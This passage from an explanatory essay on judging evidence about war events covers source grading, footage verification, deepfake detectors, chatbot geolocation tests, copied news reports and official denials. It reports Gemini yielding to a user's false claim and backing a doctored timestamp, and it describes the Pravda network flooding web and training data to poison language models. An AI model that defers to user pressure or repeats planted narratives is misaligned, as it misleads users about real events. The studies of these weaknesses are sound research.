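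Analysts find this difficult. They tend to give matching grades, such as A with 1 or B with 2, and to let the letter influence the number. They are also less consistent when one grade is favorable and the other is not. In a 1970s experiment, US Army captains interpreted the same codes in two different tasks, and about a third of the comparisons were inconsistent or ambiguous.

There is also a problem in principle, because a source's record affects how probable its report is, so nobody can ignore the letter when forming a final credence. The code makes more sense as a record of the inputs to that credence. The letter is a rough guide to the likelihood ratio of the source's word, and the number reflects how well the claim fits everything else.

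### True footage from untrustworthy people

Good verification methods depend as little as possible on the source's honesty. The rebels can easily put any death toll they like in a press release, but to fake the market video they would have to get the skyline, shadows and damage right and make them all match videos from strangers' phones. If the video passes those checks, it matters much less that the rebels posted it. It still matters somewhat, because a group known to fabricate footage is more likely to have done it again.

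An interested party can publish only genuine material and still mislead by holding back the rest, so checking what it published isn't enough. OHCHR says that an incomplete clip can be useful evidence, but that its gaps may affect how much weight it deserves.

Suppose the government drops its denial and releases 40 seconds of aerial video in which rebel fighters carry crates into the depot beside the market. Investigators confirm the place and time. If the pilots were aiming at the depot, the probability that the air force would have such a clip to publish is perhaps 0.9. But an aircraft that circled for an hour would probably have filmed the same fighters even if the pilots were aiming at the market. If that probability is 0.6, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The clip is therefore very good evidence that fighters used the depot, but poor evidence of where the pilots were aiming. An uncut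 recording up to the moment of impact could be much stronger evidence of their target.

The investigators verified what the clip shows, but the government chose which part of the hour to release. The description "the government released verified footage of the strike" leaves out that choice.

### What generated video changes

Three staff members of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document abuses on video, argue in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* that generative AI weakens assumptions investigators have relied on. One is that footage is more likely to be genuine if someone can work out where it was filmed.

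In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video, apparently filmed from a CCTV screen, of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran. Fact-checkers and forensics experts declared it genuine, and one investigator worked out the precise coordinates of two strikes. But AI-detection specialists consulted by WITNESS found blurring that might have come from an edit, and thought the explosion affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. The experts never resolved the disagreement.

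Nobody disputed the strikes, which other evidence documented well, so the doubt about the clip gives little reason to question whether or where a strike happened. The doubt matters for details that only the clip shows, such as what the blast did to the people crossing the road.

The WITNESS staff also describe major international newsrooms mistakenly validating a video from Israel of its strike on Evin Prison in Tehran. The staff count the video as fabricated footage of a real event. Checking the location alone could not have exposed such a video, because a fake can show the right building at the right address.

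Suppose that genuine footage from a street matches satellite images 95% of the time, and that a fake matches 2% of the time because forgers rarely get the buildings right. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, enough to raise a credence of 0.5 that the footage is genuine to 0.98. If better software lets 30% of fakes match, the same check, done equally well, has a ratio of about 3.2 and raises the credence to only 0.76.

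WITNESS staff say that fully invented scenes that survive rigorous geolocation are not yet a widespread threat, because video models still struggle to reproduce the details of real places consistently. Altering authentic footage is easier, and if someone adds a rocket launcher to footage of a real street, every landmark still matches, so geolocation won't detect the edit.

The other two assumptions in their argument are that investigators can repeat one another's work and that openly available data limit bias. The evidence here is mostly about chatbots that give different answers when a question is reworded, or that fix on a single clue. That is a good reason not to hand verification to a chatbot, but it does not show that the older methods have stopped working for people who still do the work themselves.

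Generated media's share of the problem is hard to estimate. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* counted more than 5,000 user-written correction notes on X that had mentioned AI-generated content since the start of the conflict. They were still a small share of the disputed material on the platform, and a note that mentions AI doesn't establish that anyone used it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who studies online deception, argues in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that generated material misleads people most effectively when it appears beside real material and they scroll past too quickly to examine either.

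### Detectors and provenance labels

Software that estimates whether a picture or video is AI-generated can be wrong. In the spring of 2026, some people online believed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead or wounded and that his government was hiding it with an AI double. They pointed to a press conference in which he seemed to have six fingers. Chopra (2026) reported for AFP, in *What's real anymore?*, that the clip was real, but one post about the fingers drew nearly five million views. When another video showed him in a coffee shop, a detector rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. That video was also real, and other detectors gave the opposite result, according to the version of *What's real anymore?* published in Oman Observer.

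People can easily mistake a detector's precise score for a calibrated probability. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real videos, and that one video in twenty is fake. Out of 1,000 videos, it will flag 45 fakes and 95 real ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. Detectors may also perform worse on war footage than in laboratory tests, because people film it in poor light on cheap phones and platforms compress it. For this reason, WITNESS's *TRIED Benchmark*, a set of requirements for detectors, puts real-world performance first. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025) reports that detectors are falling behind realistic longer videos.

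Some files carry provenance labels, which are added when the file is created or edited. Under C2PA, the most prominent standard, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of where the file came from and how it was changed. A valid record from a camera is evidence that the image wasn't fabricated later. It doesn't guarantee that the caption is accurate, and a camera will also sign a photo of a staged scene.

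Investigators can infer very little from a missing provenance label. WITNESS's *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI* expects that much online content will never have traceable provenance. If genuine phone videos and fakes both usually lack a label, its absence barely changes the odds that a video is fake. An AI system that distrusted every unlabelled video would dismiss most of what witnesses film in a poor country at war.

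### Dismissing real footage as fake

When explosions hit Tehran on June 13, 2025, the Persian-language fact-checking group Factnameh expected the usual old pictures with false captions, but at first it found none. EDMO's *The First AI War* describes how people were posting many authentic images, which other users falsely called fake. Some claimed that a real photograph of a body in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria.

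Propagandists can also fabricate evidence that real images are fake. In April 2024, somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a real photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and others circulated the result as evidence that images of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, traced the picture back to the original, but the altered version kept circulating, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). During the 2026 war with Iran, people used technical-looking analyses to discredit authentic evidence. A coloured heatmap over a photograph looks like forensic work, and few readers can tell what it measures. In *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) find this tactic more troubling than the flood of fakes.

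WITNESS runs a rapid response force of media forensics experts who examine suspected deepfakes. In about a third of the cases they analysed, the material was authentic and someone had falsely labelled it AI-generated. This rate doesn't apply to online video in general, because people refer only cases they already suspect or dispute. Still, it means a claim that something is AI-generated is weak evidence, even in cases that seem worth an expert's time.

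Experiments have had mixed results on how much people gain by falsely calling real footage a deepfake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of an American politician, one of two used in the study, slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine a claim that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology from the politician or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied, and 3.0 each when they apologised.

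An apology admits the offence, however, so confessing may account for part of the gap. Grohmann and colleagues also measured whether people thought the video was manipulated. The lie raised that belief by almost a point on a seven-point scale, but this explained only about a sixth of the liars' advantage in leadership ratings.

Earlier American experiments, which Grohmann and colleagues set out to re-examine, compared politicians falsely calling a scandal misinformation with politicians saying nothing. When people read about the scandal, the false claims cut the share who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims mostly had no effect when people saw the scandal on video. The dividend therefore seems substantial for written reports and uncertain for video. All of these experiments used a single embarrassing incident, and a denial may be harder to sustain against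 a dozen recordings of the same air strike.

### Which steps can an AI do?

Bellingcat has tested chatbots on geolocation since 2023, when it gave Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard photographs along with the name of the city and asked for coordinates. GIJN's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* reports poor results. Bing placed Edmonton's city hall at a bridge that wasn't in the picture. For a street in Ottawa, it cited a nonexistent Flickr album and reported the camera model and exposure settings, although Bellingcat had removed all such data.

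By April 2025 the models had "improved dramatically", according to Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, whom Willison (2025) quotes. Higgins compared the change to getting an electric whisk, which works faster but leaves the cook to check the result. In June, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's holiday photos, for a total of 500 tests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and was one of three ChatGPT models that beat Google Lens, an ordinary reverse image search, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that the margin was small and that the other models did worse than Lens.

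Two months later Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models, leaving out five photos it had since published. It scored answers from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place. Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, and the €200-a-month Pro version did no better than o4-mini-high on five of the hardest photos. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes one photo, taken in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, of a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind it. Only AI Mode named the right town. Many older models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, even though its Ferris wheel stands on a pier, and the two newest GPT models chose France.

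Talreja and colleagues tested the models' explanations as well as their answers. Three expert players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from Google Street View, wrote down the clues that led them to each location. The researchers scored from 0 to 100 how closely each model's clues agreed with the experts'.

| Who answered | Correct country (%) | Agreement with experts' clues |
|---|---|---|
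| Human experts | 90 to 97 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58 | 24 |
| A model told the location but shown no picture | – | 18 |

The experts' agreement with one another reaches only 57, because each picks different clues, so a score in the forties is less bad than it looks. It is more worrying that a model can invent a plausible list of clues without seeing the picture (bottom row), and that the small Llama model did only slightly better. Talreja and colleagues found that models often jumped to a country and then gave reasons for it, some based on details that were not in the image. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations of any model but was the least accurate of the commercial ones, so a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee a correct location.

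Investigators also need a far more precise location than the right country. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,207 street panoramas and found that they could infer the broad region but struggled with fine visual detail and precise positions. Newer models probably do better, but the scores may overstate how well any model would locate shaky footage of a bombed street, because Street View pictures are sharp and most show intact streets in daylight.

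Tests that WITNESS staff described for the Reuters Institute show a different weakness. The staff took a photo of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025, edited it to make the building look intact, and added a CCTV timestamp from that October. When they asked when the picture was taken, Gemini used the shadows and the activity in the street to support the false time. It mentioned the fire only after they asked whether the building still looked like that. In another test, Gemini correctly identified Kyiv as the location of a missile strike in a photo, then changed its answer to Los Angeles when the user claimed to have read that the photo showed the fires there.

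An AI system can already do much of the work, such as translating captions, searching for earlier copies, calculating the sun's position and suggesting where a street might be. Hagin recommends treating a language model as an advanced search engine and having a person check its suggestions. A system could do some of that checking itself by opening the satellite image and comparing each landmark, provided that it actually has the image and reports the features that don't fit. It can turn a lead such as "This looks like Noordwijk" into evidence by giving coordinates and a list of matching buildings that the user can find on a map.

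## When do several reports count as more than one?

Many of the reports a search returns about a developing event agree with each other. Within hours of the market explosion, for example, forty outlets may carry the same account. Their agreement should make a reader more confident only to the extent that the reports are independent, meaning that each outlet gathered its information separately and one could be wrong without the others being wrong.

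### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three newspapers report that a bomb hit the market, and a reader starts at even odds. Each report is three times as likely to appear if a bomb fell as if none did. If the reports are independent, the reader can multiply the likelihood ratios:

1:1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:1

Odds of 27 to 1 are a credence of 27/28, or about 96%. But if the second and third newspapers copied the first, they would have printed the story whether or not it was true. Given the first report, each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, a credence of 75%.

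The mistake grows with the number of copies. Ten independent reports, each with a ratio of only 1.5, give odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%, while ten copies of one such report give 60%.

A reprint sometimes adds a little evidence. If an editor phones the town before reprinting a report of an explosion, and would drop the story if nobody there had heard a blast, then the decision to print reflects that call as well as the original report.

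Many reports are partly dependent. Suppose two newspapers each interview the same police official, who would blame a bomb 60% of the time if one fell and 20% of the time if none did. A newspaper prints the statement 90% of the time if the official made it, and 5% of the time if not, because reporters mishear and misattribute. (These numbers are invented.)

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Credence, from even odds |
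|---|---|---|
| One newspaper quotes the official | 2.5 | 72% |
| Two newspapers quote the official | just under 3 | 75% |
| Two newspapers, wrongly treated as independent | 6.5 | 87% |

The second newspaper's report makes it nearly certain that the official spoke, but gives no further evidence about whether the official was right. A hundred more such reports could not raise the ratio above 3. If one of the newspapers also sent a reporter to look at the crater, the reporter's observation would be new evidence with its own ratio.

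Reports can be independent about one part of a claim and copies about another. Two residents who filmed the smoke from different streets count as two sources for the explosion. But if both took the figure of 60 dead from the rebels' press officer, they count as one source for the death toll. Witnesses who never spoke to each other can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Ten people may all report a jet because they heard the same roar, which a rocket can also make.

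### How one report becomes many

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how much news is copied text. They sampled 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019, and used software to find articles from different outlets that shared most of their five-word sequences. The software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so left out many articles' near-copies.

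The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets had printed the same news agency story, known as wire copy. Another 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated, meaning that one outlet had licensed the piece from another. Eight pairs reproduced the same press release or statement, and in one an outlet had simply republished another's article. The other 27 were mistakes where the software had matched shared boilerplate such as login pages. Removing the boilerplate eliminated nearly all the mistakes and left the overall share at 18.9%.

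Wire copy usually carries the agency's name, so a careful reader can spot it. Common ownership is harder to spot. A shared press release can be harder still, because two reporters may each reword it and add local details.

Sometimes a claim comes back to the person who started it. A blogger posts a rumour, a newspaper repeats it without naming the blogger, and the blogger cites the newspaper as confirmation. This is called circular reporting, and it has misled professionals too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, information from forged documents about uranium from Niger reached several Western intelligence services, whose reports then seemed to confirm one another. Britain said it had other evidence.

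### The two-source rule

Newsrooms guard against this by requiring a second source. The US broadcaster PBS generally expects its producers to have at least two authoritative, independent, on-the-record sources before a programme carries breaking news or a controversial claim. Under its 2009 rules on anonymous sources, AP routinely requires more than one source and tells reporters to hold a story while they look for confirmation. Reporters must also ask how the source knows, which can reveal that two sources heard the same thing at the same briefing.

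The rule sets a minimum number of sources, not a minimum credence. Two independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 3 each raise even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the claim was surprising and started at 1 to 9, the same two sources raise it only to 50%. AP also allows a rare exception for a single authoritative source whose information is so detailed that its accuracy isn't in question. This fits the arithmetic, because one person with direct knowledge can provide stronger evidence than two who are guessing.

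### What language models do with copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", and showed them to four models as one-sentence reports from invented outlets. Because the people were invented, the reports were the models' only real evidence. The models had to answer "True" or "False".

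The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted. In the fourth column, a note told the model that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
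| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the experiment shows what leads a model to accept a claim, not how well it detects lies.

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies of a report as confirmation. For both Gemini models, the increase in acceptance from one report to three copies was not statistically significant. Flash already accepted almost any single report, so its acceptance could not rise much.

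When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so both repetition and the number of different outlet names mattered. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, and prompt length did not fully explain the drop.

The effect remained when phi4 could answer "Unsure" as well as yes or no. It chose "Unsure" for about two thirds of the claims after one report, but called 96% of the claims true after three copies.

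A model that reasoned correctly from the note would be only as confident as it was after one report. Gemini Pro would then have accepted about 64% of the claims, but it accepted none, and it rejected the true claims as well. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. A plain table of each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, had almost the same effect on Pro and cut Flash's acceptance to 49%. Labelling copies as independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance. So telling a model where reports came from can make it more sceptical, but an incorrect label could lead it to reject true news.

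All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and two are very small, so we can infer little about the newest chatbots from these percentages. But the same weakness appeared in earlier work that Metales and colleagues cite, where repetition even reversed models' preference for institutional sources.

### Removing copies first

A developer can instead remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues grouped linked articles into chains and showed the model only the earliest report from each. They first tried this in a simulated news stream, in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies. Showing one report per chain reduced the share of copied false claims that the four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims they accepted also fell, by an average of at most 4.2 points.

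The gain was limited because one missed copy looks like a second source. The software catches 92% of lightly edited copies, so it has a 43% chance (0.92^10) of catching all ten.

The software also fails on rewrites. Three language models each reworded 200 articles, and it linked none of the 600 results to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measures what share of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report are missing from an earlier one. If less than 40% are new, the test counts the later report as a copy. It caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4, or 74% when phi4 had also invented details to make them look like original reporting. It wrongly counted a report as a copy in only one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

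The researchers then inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both tests on them. The table shows the percentage of false claims accepted.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama, all reports | Llama, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| AI rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| AI rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
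| Two colluding sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The result for reprints looks better than it should, because the same software had been used to find those chains. The results for rewrites don't have that problem. But the share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama, which had been relying on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

Removing copies did not help against collusion, in which two sources agree on a lie and write it up separately. The second test recognised only 17% of pairs of articles based on the same press release or agency story, because reporters usually add names and figures of their own.

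Metales and colleagues also tried an automatic two-source rule, which accepted any claim that appeared in two chains without asking a model to judge it. In the simulation, the rule accepted 57% of copied lies and every colluding lie. It also rejected the half of the true claims that the researchers had given only one original source.

An AI system that recorded where each claim came from would not have to guess from the wording whether reports share a source. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that keeps the chain of sources behind every claim, borrowing from the methods Islamic scholars use to grade reports about Muhammad. It does not count agreement between chains that share an upstream source or depend on the same family of AI models. The system passed its tests, but the "weak" sources in them were good sources deliberately given a low grade. Breaking news also seldom comes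 with a complete chain of sources.

### Flooding the web with one story

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that may be trying to exploit this weakness. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 sites that look independent but take their content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is one reason researchers suspect the content is meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

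If all 150 sites in the Pravda network repeat a statement by the Russian defence ministry, the evidence is still one statement. The copies are harder to recognise once other sites have picked them up. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian. A chatbot that cites such a page may seem to be relying on Wikipedia when the claim came from state media.

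Researchers disagree about how well the flooding works. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", though he has an obvious interest in making the method sound effective.

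Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to allow for random variation, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly without endorsing the claim. The citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. They conclude that the cause is usually a "data void", a topic on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than successful grooming. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

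Alena Radina is also sceptical in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the two NewsGuard stories she tried, but that is a very small test, and 13 questions is not many either. The two explanations are also compatible, because a network that copies millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not anyone targeted them, and the user gets the same wrong answer either way.

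The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how bad the answers can be in those gaps. The group asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Both repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, but that figure includes answers that attributed the claim to its source or disputed it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. These shares are closer to what Alyukov and colleagues measured but still far above 5%, as one would expect from questions chosen to hit data voids.

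The largest study suggests that the covert network matters less than openly Russian sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1% of those citations. The overall rate did not rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute the citations more to how assistants choose sources than to a coordinated campaign. Most of the citations were on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain them. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

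Flooding could also work through training data, where its effects would be harder to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that by November 2025, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held about 40,000 of the network's English pages, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects this to skew future models, but 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive of billions, and developers filter what they take from it. DFRLab got an older Meta model to reproduce a Russian state media article that the archive had saved at least 17 times, but could not do the same with another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages there. Some developers already take precautions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes removing the Pravda domains from a model's training data.

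Blocking the sites during a search is easier, but may not change the answer. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Claude agreed with the contested claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it, too few to show a real difference. In *SWARM*, a study of Russian propaganda in search results, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found that a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting the propaganda, because mainstream outlets carry such material too.

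GDI collected AI answers on whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence at all. One answer, from Claude, handled the question well. It attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, and added that every report Claude had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry and that Claude could find no independent confirmation. Readers of that answer can see that the reports all rely on one source, the ministry.

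## How much should an official denial count?

Once a reader has traced forty reports back to a single ministry, they still have to decide how much the ministry's word is worth. The ministry may have a lot to lose by admitting a strike, but its denial is evidence all the same, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong:

P(denial if responsible) ÷ P(denial if not responsible)

People who dismiss a denial with "they would say that anyway" mean that guilty and innocent governments deny equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the denial shows nothing. This is often nearly right, but it is truer of some governments than of others.

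### The arithmetic

Suppose a government, when accused, denies 80% of the strikes it carried out and 98% of those it didn't. (These numbers and the others below are invented.) The table shows how its statements change the credence of someone who starts at even odds, and compares this government with one that admits half its strikes.

| Statement | Probability if responsible | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Credence in responsibility |
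|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, from a government that admits a fifth of its strikes | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Denial, from a government that admits half | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Admission, from the first government | 0.20 | 0.005 | 40 | 98% |

The first government's denial changes little because it was expected. Starting from even odds on the claim, there was an 89% chance that this government would deny the strike and only about a 10% chance that it would admit it. A response that likely can't change the odds much, but a rare one, such as an admission, can.

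The second government's denials count for more because it admits more. A government that denied every accusation would have a ratio of 1, so its denials would provide no evidence, even when they were true.

After someone photographs the tail fin at the market, the observer is about 92% confident that the air force was responsible, before counting any denial. A denial from the first government would lower that to 90%, and one from the more candid government would lower it to 85%. An answer that gives the denial and the tail fin equal space, as if they cancelled out, would badly misstate the evidence.

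Readers who find it hard to estimate the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio can use a shortcut from *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an essay by CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick about experiments at the agency. They can assume the odds were even before the statement and estimate the odds after it. The new odds equal the likelihood ratio, because multiplying 1:1 by the ratio gives the ratio itself.

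Zlotnick recommended the shortcut for statements that are meant to change events. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped the warning would stop the shipment, which is a reason to lower the odds that missiles were on their way. A mechanical analyst might raise the odds instead, because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if missiles were coming. The same problem arises when a minister publicly forbids strikes on markets a week before an explosion at a market. The order may have made a strike less likely, or the minister may have given it because pilots had been hitting markets.

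### What makes a denial stronger or weaker

A spokesperson who denies a strike two hours after it happened may not have talked to the pilots yet. Suppose the more candid government's spokesperson has a one-in-four chance of knowing the facts by then, and otherwise issues a denial 70% of the time, whether or not the strike happened. The ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.84, so the denial lowers a 50% probability to 46% instead of 34%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), describes a juror who faces the same problem in choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. An AI system can likewise ask which records an official had seen before speaking.

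How much a denial should count also depends on what the government risks if it is caught lying. A government that knows several people filmed the aircraft risks a humiliating correction, so it is less likely to deny a strike it carried out than one that controls the site and expects no inquiry. Alexander Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* discusses ways to give experts a stake in being right. One of his examples is a story about the Chinese officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines' computers from the Y2K bug, who were on a plane in the air as the year 2000 began. Guerrero notes that penalties and rewards work only if outsiders can eventually observe whether the expert was right, and they often can't when a government denies a secret operation.

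A denial is stronger when it includes details that others can check. A guilty government takes a risk if it says, "We had no aircraft within 50 kilometres between 10:00 and 11:00, and here are the radar tracks," because one video of a jet could expose it. If the tracks hold up when checked, they are documentary evidence, and the speaker's honesty matters much less. If they are false, the denial may count as evidence of guilt, because an innocent government seldom needs to invent an alibi. False tracks aren't proof of guilt, though, since officials also make honest mistakes with records, especially in the first few hours.

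The exact wording can also limit what a denial covers. "We did not target the market" is a denial of intent, and the government's forces may still have hit the market by accident. "Our forces do not attack civilians" describes a general policy without addressing the particular strike. An AI system that summarised either statement as "the government denied the strike" would be reporting a denial the government had not made.

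A government can also say that it is investigating, or say nothing. The next table gives invented probabilities for five possible responses. Each column adds up to 1, so if innocent governments rarely give one response, they must usually give one of the others.

| Response | Probability if responsible | Probability if not | Credence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial with checkable records | 0.05 | 0.30 | 14% |
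| Bare denial | 0.50 | 0.60 | 45% |
| "Under investigation" | 0.25 | 0.07 | 78% |
| No comment | 0.10 | 0.025 | 80% |
| Admission | 0.10 | 0.005 | 95% |

If a government rarely says "under investigation" when it has nothing to hide, the phrase suggests guilt. But an army that opens an inquiry into every report of civilian deaths would use the phrase whether or not it was responsible, so it would barely change the odds. The same goes for "no comment" from a police force that never discusses its operations. An AI system therefore needs to know how a body usually responds in order to interpret such statements. An inquiry that produces nothing for a year is stronger evidence of guilt, since an innocent government would normally want to publish the result.

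People can read too much into silence. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* describes Earl Warren, then a California official, telling a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. If sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be evidence against one, however weak. Likewise, if a reader counts an admission as evidence of guilt, at least one other possible response has to count as evidence against it.

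It also matters which official is speaking. A president who answers a shouted question may be guessing, and may face no consequences for being wrong. If presidents answering this way deny 90% of real strikes and 95% of strikes that never happened, a denial lowers a 50% probability only to 49%. An agency that has interviewed the crew, listed its evidence and signed a finding risks more if it is wrong. If it would clear a guilty air force 30% of the time and an innocent one 90% of the time, a finding that clears the air force lowers a 50% probability to 25%. "The government denies it" could describe either statement, so an answer should name the speaker and the date, and say whether the statement was based on an investigation.

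Statements about current policy also go out of date. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet leaders' public assurance in the summer of 1962 that their growing military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them had no reason to think they would keep to that policy forever, because governments change their minds. A denial of a past strike doesn't go out of date like this, but a government may quietly drop it. If officials repeated their denial daily until the tail fin appeared and have avoided the subject since, an AI system shouldn't present the old statement as their current position.

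### Statements against interest

An admission is strong evidence because an innocent party almost never makes one. US courts apply the same reasoning to hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude hearsay, but *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* in the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them admit a statement against interest when the person who made it can't testify. A reasonable person must have had reason to make the statement only if they believed it, because it threatened their money or property, weakened a legal claim of theirs, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution.

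The Supreme Court said in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) that reasonable people, even those who are "not especially honest", tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. This reasoning doesn't depend on the speaker's character, so it is useful for judging admissions by governments and armed groups with poor records.

The Court read the rule narrowly, to cover only the remarks that damage the speaker and not the self-serving ones around them. The same distinction applies to official admissions. Suppose the government concedes that its aircraft bombed the market but adds that the crew hit it by accident and that the rebels had forced shoppers to stay near the depot. The government had a strong reason not to concede the bombing, so that part is credible. The other two claims reduce its blame, so they need separate evidence. An AI system that reported the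 whole statement as "the government has admitted" would make the excuses seem as credible as the admission.

People sometimes confess falsely to protect someone else, so a legal handbook's view, cited in a report from New Jersey Courts, that nobody would knowingly make a self-damaging statement unless it were true is too strong. In criminal cases, the federal rule on such statements requires supporting evidence if the statement exposes its maker to prosecution.

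In a war, claiming responsibility may serve the speaker's interest. Armed groups sometimes claim attacks they didn't carry out, because a successful attack brings recruits and prestige. If a group claims 60% of its own attacks and 10% of other people's, its claim has a ratio of 6 and raises a 50% probability to 86%, well short of the 98% for the government's reluctant admission. Whether a statement is against interest therefore depends on what its audience will think of the speaker. A group might boast about attacking a barracks, but few would want credit for attacking a crowded market.

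### The same test for accusers

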